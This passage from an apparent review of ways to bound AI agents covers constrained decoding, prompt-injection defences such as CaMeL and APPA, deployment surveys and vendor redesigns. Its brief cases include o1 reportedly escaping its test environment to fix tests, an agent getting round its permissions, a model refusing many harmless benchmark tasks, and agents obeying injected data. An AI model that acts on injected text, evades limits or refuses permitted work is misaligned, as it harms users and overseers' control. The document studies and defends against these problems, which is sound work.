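| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| QwQ-32B | 38 | 43 | 46 |

In one problem, the model had to write a formula for the cost of hiring a vehicle when the first few hours are free. With the mask on throughout, it wrote a valid formula that charged for the free hours. With no mask, it reasoned well but used an operation that the grammar didn't allow. With CRANE, it wrote a correct formula. However, the reasoning makes the output longer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used about 159 tokens per problem with CRANE and 27 with the mask on throughout. CRANE also gives a weaker guarantee that the output will be valid, because the mask isn't applied until the model writes the opening marker. Under CRANE, 88 percent of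 QwQ-32B's formulas were valid, compared with 91 percent under the full mask.

Free reasoning also reduces the distortion the mask causes. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that Z depends on the text so far, so a draft containing the answer can raise the probability of the legal tokens that express it. If the model first writes "The kettle came cracked, so the reason is damage", it will probably start the label with "damaged", and the mask will remove little probability.

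Developers can get a similar effect by calling the model twice, first to answer freely and then to reformat the answer. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons on open models and worsened them in two, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the model think privately before giving a structured answer improved results in 43 comparisons and worsened them in 11.

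A single call can also be enough. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies the mask only after the model produces a chosen trigger token. The trigger has to be one that the model won't write by accident, or the mask will interrupt unfinished reasoning. In the same team's later experiments, moving the reasoning from inside the JSON to before it raised Llama 3 8B's score on the last-letter task from 2.0 to 71.0 percent, with the mask applied to the answer in both cases. The newer Qwen3.5-9B improved only from 88.9 to 92.8 percent, and Qwen3-8B lost 3 points.

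Performance drops most when the format leaves no room for reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini solved 60 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems in free text, but 10 percent when the interface forced it to reply with a function call and it filled in the function's arguments without writing any reasoning first. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that rigid schemas reduce performance most in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, for which keeping to the format is a substantial part of the work.

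Current commercial models seem much less affected. *Prove What You Can* tested five small ones, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a detailed schema that put a free-text reasoning field before each structured entry. Their accuracy was within 0.1 points of what they achieved with a much simpler format on one dataset, and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

### A free sketch with constrained names

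Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, apply the mask at many small points within one piece of code. They call the method "decode-time grammars". It targets what they call ghost references, which are names that look plausible but refer to nothing. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B had to multiply two stored blocks of numbers in TileLang, a specialised language for graphics processors. It wrote:

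```
T.gemm(ictensor_q_newQ, B_shared, C_local)
```

The grammar accepts any identifier in the first position, so it accepts this line even though the program never declared `ictensor_q_newQ`. A grammar written in advance can't list the right names because the model generates some of them as it writes the program.

Decode-time grammars build the list during generation. The model sketches the program and chooses its overall approach. Each time the model declares a name, the software adds the name and its type to a table. When the sketch reaches a place that needs a name, the software looks up the suitable entries, turns them into a small grammar and masks everything else. If the program has declared the blocks `A_shared` and `B_shared`, the model can choose only between those two. In the published example, the open position allowed 32,451 first tokens.

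Zhang and colleagues prove that no undeclared name can appear in such a position if the masking software implements the grammar correctly. The model can still choose the wrong declared name, and the method doesn't check numerical values, the order of calls or whether the program finishes. If the table contains no suitable name, the system can fall back to a looser grammar, but then the guarantee no longer holds.

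Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on database queries, where the table lists the columns that exist. The share of queries returning the right result rose from 76 percent with no constraint to 100 percent. They also report that all 90 queries named a nonexistent column when the grammar allowed any identifier as a column name. A loose grammar can therefore be much worse than none, and 76 percent is the fairer baseline. The queries were a selected set, so the perfect score probably overstates how well the method would do on harder ones. The method generated text 10.6 to 17.8 percent more slowly than a standard constrained decoder.

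This kind of mask may still be necessary with better models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a far larger model than Qwen3-0.6B, repeatedly wrote `T.Buffer` instead of `T.Tensor` in TileLang programs. `T.Buffer` is the usual spelling in a related language. Familiarity with a similar language can make the wrong name highly probable, but the mask removes it regardless of its probability.

### Where a restriction costs least

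A restriction usually does the least harm when it applies after the model has worked out what to say, at a point where code can list the legal options and the right one is among them. In the refund workflow, the model could first describe the complaint in a sentence and then choose a label. The list should keep "other", or the mask will force a false label on any unforeseen complaint. The gains on DDXPlus suggest that simple classification may not need the sentence.

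The mask should also allow the output that the prompt specifies. Nguyen and colleagues told models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", then masked those two words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6 to 85.8 percent, although the substitutes could express the same judgement.

Restricting the reasoning is riskier, because developers rarely know which line of thought will succeed. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped, but it reduced Qwen3.5-4B's score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 6.6 points.

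## Tests under hostile input

The earlier experiments used inputs that were not designed to cause trouble. A deployed system may also read text from people who want it to misbehave. In a prompt injection, text that the system should treat only as data, such as an email or a web page, contains something that the model takes as an instruction. Models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text, and nothing guarantees that they will keep the two apart.

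A filter that misses 1 percent of harmful messages may be good enough against accidents, but an attacker can search for the messages it misses, so low error rates are less reassuring here than in the earlier calculations. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, accept that filters and better training make attacks harder, but they think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents that can do less.

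The refund workflow's developers set its possible effects in advance, so a hostile message can influence which of them occurs but can't add another. In the agent loop, a hostile message can influence which tools the model uses, in what order and with what values.

### Six restrictive designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

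In the action-selector design, the model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the result. A customer service chatbot built this way might link a customer to her last order or to the page for changing her password, but it couldn't tell her what the order contained.

Plan-then-execute is the security version of the plan-first designs described earlier. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, the assistant commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, before it sees any entries. A hostile entry can change the text of the email, but it can't add a third step. Code-then-execute replaces the list of steps with a program, which may contain branches and call a separate model to process untrusted text.

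The map-reduce design gives each document to its own model, which has no dangerous tools and returns a narrow answer, such as whether a file is an invoice. Code then combines the answers, or checks their form and passes them to a second model to combine. A hostile file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system reads the other files.

The dual-model design has a privileged model that plans and uses tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a named variable. The privileged model can pass on the variable without seeing its contents, so it can email an address found in a document it has never read.

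Context minimisation is for cases where the user may be the attacker. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the system deletes the customer's message before the model writes the reply.

| Design | Freedom it removes | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Seeing the results of actions | Tasks in which one step depends on the result of another |
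| Plan-then-execute | Choosing tools after reading data | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds |
| Map-reduce | Carrying free text from one document into later steps | Comparing documents closely or combining them into prose |
| Dual model | Reading untrusted text while holding tools | Plans that respond to the details of a document |
| Code-then-execute | Departing from the program | Tasks with a turn that the program did not anticipate |
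| Context minimisation | Seeing the request while writing the reply | Replies that depend on how the customer phrased the request |

Designers can combine these designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use action selection and context minimisation for a customer service chatbot. They use only the dual-model design for a software engineering agent, whose work is much less predictable.

### How CaMeL works

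CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is a working version of code-then-execute. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it handles a request:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a Python program. At this point it has seen no emails, web pages or other outside data.
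2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step requires understanding outside text, the program calls a second model, which can return data but can't use tools.
3. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and which other values it depends on. It attaches permissions to the values accordingly.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those permissions against a security policy. For example, a policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

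Suppose a user asks the system to send Priya a summary of the notes from Monday's meeting. The program finds the notes, has the second model summarise them and emails the result to Priya. Text hidden in the notes can't add a recipient, because the planning model never reads the notes, but it could still distort the summary. If Priya has no right to read the notes, the policy stops the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the main guarantee "control-flow integrity". Outside text may determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't create a new one. The guarantee covers the choice of actions, while protecting the values passed to those actions depends on the policies. Both protections also depend on correct software. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies, so a value may keep its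 trusted label even though untrusted data helped determine it.

### The cost in completed tasks

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks involve simulated office software, banking, messaging and travel booking. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing the original papers on CaMeL and a related system, FIDES, that these systems reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent.

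Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security and task completion with newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents that take instructions from a central one. This division barely changed how difficult the tasks were for undefended models. In the CaMeL condition, every agent ran CaMeL with its security policies switched off, so the results show only the effect of separating planning from data.

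| Model | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Average | 67.6% | 44.1% | 12.9% | 0.2% |

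CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered task completion by about 24 percentage points on average. Completion fell much less for the two strongest models than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fable 5's figures are hard to interpret because it refused many harmless tasks, possibly after identifying the benchmark as a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1 to 84.4 percent. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL also reduced completion for all five models, by an average of 21.6 points.

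GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so for this model the benchmark shows a 13-point loss and no benefit. That doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested. The benchmark's attacks may be too easy for current models, and Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) left AgentDojo out of their tests in *APPA* partly for this reason. For strong models, the benchmark now measures CaMeL's effect on performance better than its security benefit.

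Most of the lost tasks failed because CaMeL, like other plan-first designs, can't add an unforeseen step after reading the data. It also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers added full descriptions of these formats. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL also ran significantly slower than lighter defences, because it writes a whole program, whereas an ordinary agent only selects a tool.

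The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the handoff between agents. One agent correctly treated text as data, but the central agent then included it in its instructions to another, so securing each agent separately was not enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving data its own channel between agents. After that, no attack succeeded against any model, but average completion fell further, from 44 to 35 percent.

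The principle may be harder to apply to less structured work. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate on command-line tasks, with rules derived only from the user's request, as in CaMeL. The gate reduced task completion somewhat but left the attack success rate about the same. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation. A likely difficulty is that a command line is one very general tool, so a rule that permits its use blocks few actions.

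### APPA and the blocked agent

Systems that track untrusted data tend to become more restrictive as they run. Once an agent has read an unvetted web page, everything it does may depend on that page, so the system blocks actions that require trusted data. Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA to deal with this problem by letting an ordinary agent loop continue after a block.

APPA gives the agent's working context a label (R, t), where R is the set of people allowed to read its contents and t is its level of trust. When the agent takes in new data with the label (R′, t′), the label becomes

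(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Chen may read another, only Ben may receive anything based on both. Reading more data can never make the label less restrictive.

Before each tool call, APPA computes what the label would be after the call and checks the call against that label. Checking only the current label would allow a tool to read a confidential ledger and email it in one step. After the call, APPA checks the returned data before the agent receives it.

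If a check fails, APPA lists the registered ways to proceed. The agent might complete a missing earlier step, obtain approval for that single call, or have trusted software clean the data. It can also read risky content in a temporary branch. For example, a support agent that needs information from a public web page can send a copy of itself to read the page. The copy may return only a ticket number, a severity level from a fixed list and a component name from another list. The main agent chooses its next step without seeing the page. This makes it possible to complete some tasks that a plan written in advance can't handle, but only if a few fixed fields contain everything the decision needs.

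Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, which has 20 longer business scenarios. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA enforcing its policies. Enforcement reduced task completion only slightly on Bench-Corp, where agents completed between 88 and 90 percent of tasks with it and between 90 and 92.5 percent without it. Without enforcement, attacks succeeded in 30 to 39.5 percent of runs. When the researchers removed the list of remedies from the agent using GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88 to 35 percent. Removing the branches instead reduced it to 56.5 percent. No attacks succeeded after either change.

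Completion was lower on AgentThreatBench, at 64 to 77 percent. The 1,320 runs repeat the same 44 task designs, so they provide less evidence than 1,320 different tasks would. Bench-Corp appears to be the team's own benchmark, and its scenarios test the kinds of rule that APPA can express. Mandl and colleagues mention an open-source preview, OpenAPPA. They also note that APPA doesn't determine where in a process the checks belong.

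Someone also has to keep the permissions up to date. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing permissions, shows that even a more generous rule can break a legitimate workflow if an early action uses up an allowance that a later action needs.

### False values in permitted places

Limiting a system to a fixed set of actions does not stop it from taking a permitted action with a false value. APPA's temporary branch might return "low" for a severe fault, and that answer would still pass the format check. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, studied this problem in 90 cases from office work, software development and an online marketplace. In one, an agent has to settle a refund dispute using the amount in the order record, but the buyer's evidence gives a higher figure. If the agent uses the buyer's figure, it calls the right tool for the right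 task but pays the wrong amount.

They tested several defences with five models. The table shows averages.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| A model that removes suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Progent, which applies rules to tools and their arguments | 15.4% | 74.9% |
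| CaMeL, with policies on where values may come from | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent barely lowered the attack rate because most of the attacks used tools that the task needed anyway. CaMeL's policies required values such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields, which probably explains some of its low attack rate. But CaMeL completed so few tasks that this rate is weak evidence of security, since failing to process most refunds also blocks most fraudulent ones. Its drop in task completion was also far larger than on AgentDojo, probably because these tasks take more of their important values from what the agent reads.

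The model that removes suspicious text had the best combination of security and task completion, although it offers no guarantee. Attacks that tried to change the agent's goal succeeded 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.1 percent for attacks that misstated the current situation. Misstatements are harder to filter because a false figure can look like any other figure.

Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. The refund workflow already does this for the amount, which code takes from the shop's records. This doesn't protect the shop against a false claim that the kettle arrived cracked, because the customer is the proper source for that information. To check her claim, the shop needs other evidence, such as a photograph.

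### Approvals and tired users

Systems can pass a blocked action to a person for approval, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Frequent approval requests are therefore a drawback in themselves, and comparisons based on completed tasks usually don't count them.

Kolluri and colleagues measure this with TCR@k, the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k human approvals per task. They point out that earlier studies allowed CaMeL and similar systems no approvals, but compared them with undefended agents that were in effect allowed unlimited approvals. Products often request approval before any action with consequences. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, requests it for every tool call that does more than read. An agent that tracks its data needs approval only when an action breaks a policy or when the agent can't establish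 that the action complies.

On AgentDojo, basic tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the share of tasks completed. Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, an agent that takes the policies into account when planning. It completed up to 9 percent more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were allowed, and it reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Some of the saving comes from letting the user approve data instead of actions. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can mark the email as trusted instead of approving ten actions. But if the user marks a hostile email as trusted without reading it carefully, the agent may carry out everything in it. The measure is how often the agent has to ask, on the assumption that the user answers correctly, so it can't show whether users who receive fewer requests make better decisions.

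## Deployed systems: surveys, practice and case reports

Most companies that run agents in production seem to accept frequent human involvement, even though tired reviewers may approve actions carelessly. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied systems with real users and found that most run only a few steps before a person intervenes. Most of the teams they interviewed had also laid out the main steps in advance.

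### How companies limit their agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, 14 with systems in full production and six with systems in a final pilot. The systems' tasks included processing insurance claims, analysing chemical data and diagnosing faults in online services. The researchers also ran a 47-question survey, which received 306 valid responses, and based their main results on the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. Because respondents could skip questions, some results rest on about 30 answers.

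| Finding | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The system follows a workflow laid out in advance | 16 of 20 | Interviews |
| It runs fewer than 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| It runs fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People check whether its outputs are correct | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Fixed rules check its outputs | 42% | 31 survey answers |
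| "Core technical performance" is the greatest difficulty | 38% | 29 survey answers |

These workflows are often looser than the refund workflow. One system that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks, but the model works on its own within each subtask. Only one team let its agent explore without such a structure. That agent updates code written for an older version of Spark, a data-processing system. It works in a sandbox, and automated tests check its changes before they can reach the live system. This is a single case, but it fits the reasoning behind propose-verify-commit designs, which let the model choose its own steps when a good check on its output comes before any harm.

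The 68 percent figure, which Pan and colleagues cite as evidence that teams use static workflows, is better evidence of how often people intervene, because step counts don't measure control flow. An agent loop that stops after four steps counts as a short run even if the model chose all four, and a fixed workflow that runs 25 steps without a pause counts as a long one.

Many of the interviewed teams also limited their agents' authority. Six gave the agent read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses faults, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. Three teams ran the agent in a sandbox or a simulated copy of the real system. One team placed a restricted set of functions between the agent and its production tools, and another gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it. That team reported that the agent could get around its limits when a tool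 and a document had conflicting permissions.

One team built something close to compiled AI to shorten its response times. The system stores common types of request with the tool calls that answer them. When a new request resembles a stored one, it runs the stored calls instead of having the model work them out again. This is fast, but a request that only looks similar could get the wrong calls.

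In the survey, 11 of 29 respondents ranked core technical performance as the greatest difficulty, and Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle. But the category also includes speed, scalability and limited computing resources, so the ranking doesn't measure reliability alone. Of the teams interviewed, seven lacked adequate tests and relied on expert review while they built them, and five found that errors increased as tasks became more complex.

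### Why common use is weak evidence of merit

These results show that bounded systems can be useful enough to deploy. They can't show that the bounds are the reason, because nobody knows how many systems of each kind failed before reaching users. Suppose 100 teams build fixed workflows and 16 of them reach production, while 20 teams build agent loops and 4 reach production. Workflows would make up 80 percent of deployed systems, the same share as in the interviews, even though agent loops were more likely to reach production (20 percent against 16).

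The survey also covered prototypes and research systems, which tended to run more steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues infer that teams deliberately reduce autonomy as they prepare for production. That may be right, but the less autonomous prototypes might have been easier to deploy, or the research systems might do different work. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same systems over time.

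Habit and regulation could produce the same pattern. Some teams had adapted an existing business process whose steps already had a fixed order. About 44 percent of the surveyed systems served finance and banking. Five interviewed teams reported that connecting the agent to older systems, with their security and compliance requirements, limited what it could do or where they could deploy it. A bank that must have an employee approve each loan will stop its agent at that point, however reliable the agent is.

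The models were also weaker than today's. Ten of the 20 teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which were among the best available at the time. A team that chose a limit of five steps in mid-2025 might choose a higher one now. But a better model did not always improve a working system, because prompts and surrounding code had come to depend on how a particular model behaved. One team kept old models running alongside new ones to avoid breaking its workflows.

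Three quarters of the teams interviewed had no set of test tasks with expected outputs. In the survey, 39 percent of respondents had compared their system with existing software, human work or another alternative without an agent. Of these, 83 percent preferred the agent, but because they were choosing between an agent and no agent, their preference has little bearing on how much freedom an agent should have.

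The sample is also weak because Pan and colleagues recruited interviewees through their professional networks and at technical events. Even if the 20 teams had been a random sample, the 95 percent interval for the share using workflows would run from about 58 to 92 percent. The interviews and the survey also seem to have reached different kinds of team, since 17 of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own agent software, while 61 percent of survey respondents used an existing framework. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence of how builders approach the problem and warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The controlled comparison by Kumar and colleagues, who cite the study as part of their motivation, is better evidence of merit.

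### Hybrids in software and chip design

*GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 275 papers on using AI to design and run computer systems, from writing software to laying out chips. It found that the most robust systems across these fields combine learned components with classical ones. It also found that research communities often reached this design without citing each other, which would make habit a less convincing explanation for the design.

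In some chip layout systems, a conventional optimisation program places the components while a learned model adjusts the program's decisions. In chip verification, a language model can translate an engineer's intentions into formal statements, and a conventional program then tests whether the design satisfies them. In data networks, a learned component can propose a policy for managing traffic while traditional mechanisms enforce safety.

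The verification example is effectively a propose-verify-commit design, though it isn't called one. Tschand and colleagues conclude that adoption depends more on having independent tools to check a model's output than on the model's ability. This would help explain why the Spark team could give its agent so much freedom. Programmers already had compilers and test suites, whereas the team handling insurance approvals had no quick way to tell whether an answer was right.

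The review is weaker evidence for bounding than it first appears. Almost any learned component works alongside some conventional software, so "hybrid" covers a very wide range of designs. Many of the learned components are not language models and never write free text. Tschand and colleagues chose breadth over complete coverage, and acknowledge that their coverage of each field may appear selective and that many of the systems are research prototypes. They report that clear separation between generating and checking components, the feature closest to bounded generativity, is still largely confined to prototypes. They also describe a shift from fixed rules to policies that adapt to changing conditions, which is making parts of these systems less predictable.

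### Two redesigned products

Google and Salesforce have both changed their agent products to give code more control over the order of steps. Their explanations of these changes are useful accounts of what can go wrong, but both companies sell the products they describe.

The first version of Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for programmers, could encode only basic sequences of steps. Google says that agents in production can get stuck in loops, bypass business rules or fail without a clear error, and that better prompts only partly prevent these failures. In version 2.0, developers can write a workflow as a graph whose steps can be ordinary code, model calls or requests for human approval.

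To show the difference between an agent and a workflow, Google built a refund process both ways. In the agent version, a model receives five tools and a prompt listing five steps to follow strictly. In the workflow version, code fetches the purchase history, a model decides whether the customer is eligible, code issues the refund, and another model call writes and sends an email. The agent used 5,152 tokens and took 7.2 seconds per run. The workflow used 2,265 tokens (56 percent fewer) and took 5.7 seconds (21 percent less).

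Google labels these figures illustrative, and the tools returned mock responses, so the times could differ with a real shop's databases and payment service. The figures cover only cost and speed, not whether each version pays the right refunds. Google writes that an agent might carry out a standard business process exactly as desired 95 times out of 100, but this is a hypothetical number used to explain the problem, not a measurement.

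The sample code also shows that a boundary's protection depends heavily on where developers place it. The model's verdict on eligibility determines whether the graph proceeds to a refund, so a message that persuades the model to answer "true" would get the money. Google nevertheless argues that a hostile message can't trigger an unauthorised refund because the graph contains no path to one. The code looks for the word "true" anywhere in the answer, so even "It is not true that this customer qualifies" would lead to a payment. The shop's refund workflow leaves the model much less to decide, because code applies the time limit and the other rules.

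Another apparent mistake is that the graph closes the ticket on a declined request without emailing the customer. The agent's prompt includes that email, seemingly whatever the decision. Developers would presumably notice this in testing.

Google concedes that fixed graphs become cumbersome when a process has many retries and branches, and offers a way to write such processes as ordinary Python. It also continues to support autonomous agents.

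Salesforce added Agent Script to Agentforce, its product for building agents, in a version that became generally available in February 2026. Agent Script lets developers set the required steps of a workflow in code. Previously, a model interpreted each request, chose the action and wrote the reply, so even a simple exchange needed at least three model calls. Salesforce reports that agents could take different routes through the same workflow, lose information when a conversation went off topic, or return to a step the customer had already finished. This inconsistency was also a problem for companies in regulated industries, which may have to show that a transaction followed a particular procedure.

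In one example, code checks the accounts, amount and limit for a bank transfer, and the model is offered the transfer function only after the checks pass. This gate limits the model's authority, but Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the variable that records whether the checks have passed, since that would bring back the variability the gate was meant to remove.

Some companies that build agents for their own use describe similar problems. According to a Salesforce customer story, the job site Indeed began with a single large prompt, and a product manager there recalled that edge cases appeared as the prompt grew. InfoQ's *QCon AI New York 2025* (2025) describes a talk by two LinkedIn engineers, who presented the main challenge of their internal agent platform as execution rather than intelligence. LinkedIn has less reason than a vendor to promote its platform. Still,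 measuring the effect of any of these changes would require error rates on comparable requests before and after.

### Stated and enforced bounds

In several evaluations in 2026, AI agents acted outside limits their developers believed were in place. A stated bound is a limit someone has written down or intends, while an enforced bound is one the running system imposes. The two can differ even when the limit is written in code.

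Agentforce has a block of code that runs after the model responds, and Salesforce recommends it as a place to enforce business rules. However, a developer can also mark an action's output as displayable to the user. If the model selects that output for display, the platform exits the reasoning loop immediately without running the block. A developer could therefore write a rule in the block and still have no enforced bound, because the model's selection determines whether the rule runs.

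Salesforce advises developers to move essential checks to the start of the next stage. By then the user has already seen the output, so a check there can prevent a wrong action later but not a wrong statement. Code at the start of a stage also runs again after every tool call and every new user message, so an instruction there to create a record may create several.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed limited their agents partly through prompts, which state bounds but don't enforce them. Interviews and surveys record what teams believe about their systems, and those beliefs may be wrong. Pan and colleagues plan to audit deployed systems directly. Developers can do a simple version of this by replacing the model with a script that always requests the forbidden action. If the action goes through, the limit depended on the model not requesting it.

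### Bounded assistants in medicine

Medical researchers have called for similar limits because a mistake can injure a patient. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, reviewed the use of AI in diagnosis and treatment. They argue that agents that can retrieve evidence, select tests and carry out a sequence of steps increase the need for bounded permissions, auditable records, error recovery and escalation to a person. They would assess each system for a specified use and group of patients, including the consequences of a wrong answer.

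A bounded assistant might collect a patient's results and suggest the next test, while only a doctor can order it. The assistant can't order a harmful test itself, but the doctor may follow a bad suggestion. Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent answers can omit important alternatives or convey unjustified certainty. Limiting the assistant's permissions doesn't prevent either fault. The doctor's judgement is the exit check, and it will be a poor check if the doctor has little time or sees only the information that the assistant selected.

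Baydili and colleagues wrote a narrative review, so their call for bounds is expert judgement rather than an experimental result. They stress that high accuracy on past records does not show that a tool is useful for diagnosis, and they ask for prospective studies, in which researchers recruit patients first and then follow what happens to them. A trial that compared a bounded assistant with ordinary care could show whether the assistant helps, but not whether the bounds are the reason. To test the bounds, researchers would need to compare the bounded assistant with a less restricted version of the same assistant and count missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and delays, including the time taken by each handover to a doctor.

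The insurance approval system in Pan and colleagues' interviews shows why such evidence is slow to collect. Its developers often learn of a mistake only from its consequences, such as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. A second model scores the confidence of each answer and sends the doubtful ones to experts. The experts also check a random sample of the others, so they may find mistakes that the second model missed.

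### An agent that was too free and a rule that was too strict

Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* reports that a deployed service agent with a broad mandate to be helpful began recommending competitors' software to Salesforce's customers. Salesforce then barred the agent from ever mentioning another company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce finally replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while maintaining the agent's identity as a Salesforce employee, and reports that this gave the right balance.

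The first failure came from an incomplete specification. Recommending a rival's product can be helpful, so the agent was arguably following its instructions, and a more capable model might have done the same. Restricting its tools would not have prevented this, because the problem was in what it wrote. Developers can learn from this case to specify what an agent should avoid as well as achieve, and to test what it writes as well as what it does.

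The strict rule failed for a different reason. It caused problems in conversations where customers had a good reason to mention another product. If Salesforce had tested the rule only on the conversations that had gone wrong, it would have appeared to work. Developers who add a bound after an incident should therefore also test it on legitimate requests that resemble the incident.

A more precise rule would have been hard to write. Code could allow the agent to name any product that works with Salesforce, but some of those products probably also compete with it. Checking names against a list wouldn't show whether the agent is explaining how to connect a product or advising the customer to buy it. That depends on the meaning of the response, which a model can often judge.

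The rule may also not have been a strict bound. Salesforce calls it deterministic but doesn't explain whether it was enforced in code or only written in the prompt. Surprisingly for an article promoting scripted control, the final remedy was an instruction that the model could still disregard.

The account gives no counts of failures before or after either change, and a company chooses which of its failures to publish. The account therefore can't show whether too much freedom or too much rigidity is the more common mistake, though it does show that these failures happen and suggests what to test for.

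Salesforce compares today's agents to interns, who begin with a script and gain freedom as they prove reliable. It expects the scripts to become more flexible as companies collect performance data. Unlike an intern, however, an agent can have its underlying model replaced overnight. The previous model's record would then be a poor guide to the new one, and the company would have to test again before deciding how much freedom to allow.

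## The alternatives, and how the comparison shifts as models improve

A company can leave its agent unrestricted and try to make it reliable in other ways. It can train the model further, monitor its actions, run it several times, make its arithmetic deterministic, or have people approve its decisions. A more radical proposal is to build models that don't act at all.

### Training and monitoring

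In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored best more likely. An agent can learn to recover from mistakes this way without anyone writing a recovery step. The best evidence that training works is the speed of recent progress. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changes to real software, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Better software around the models may account for part of the rise.

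Training only makes a behaviour more or less likely. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over two years of model releases. A model that learns to get results may also get them in ways its developers didn't want. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

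A runtime monitor lets the agent choose an action but inspects the action before it runs. Mandl and colleagues describe the Agent Control Standard from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance. The standard defines points in a run, such as the moment before a tool call, at which a separate component called a Guardian can allow, deny, modify, defer or escalate the action. A Guardian that applies fixed rules is a bound on authority, but one that relies on a model's decision may decide differently on another run. APPA probably has the best measured results for this kind of control, with no successful attacks in 1,320 runs.

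A monitor can also inspect the wrong thing. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) discusses a monitor that permits only approved terminal commands. Approving curl, a program that sends web requests, lets the agent reach everything the company's software offers over the network, but an agent denied curl can write a short script that does the same job. Bechard and colleagues would instead restrict the agent's account, for example to read-only access, because that limit applies whichever command the agent uses.

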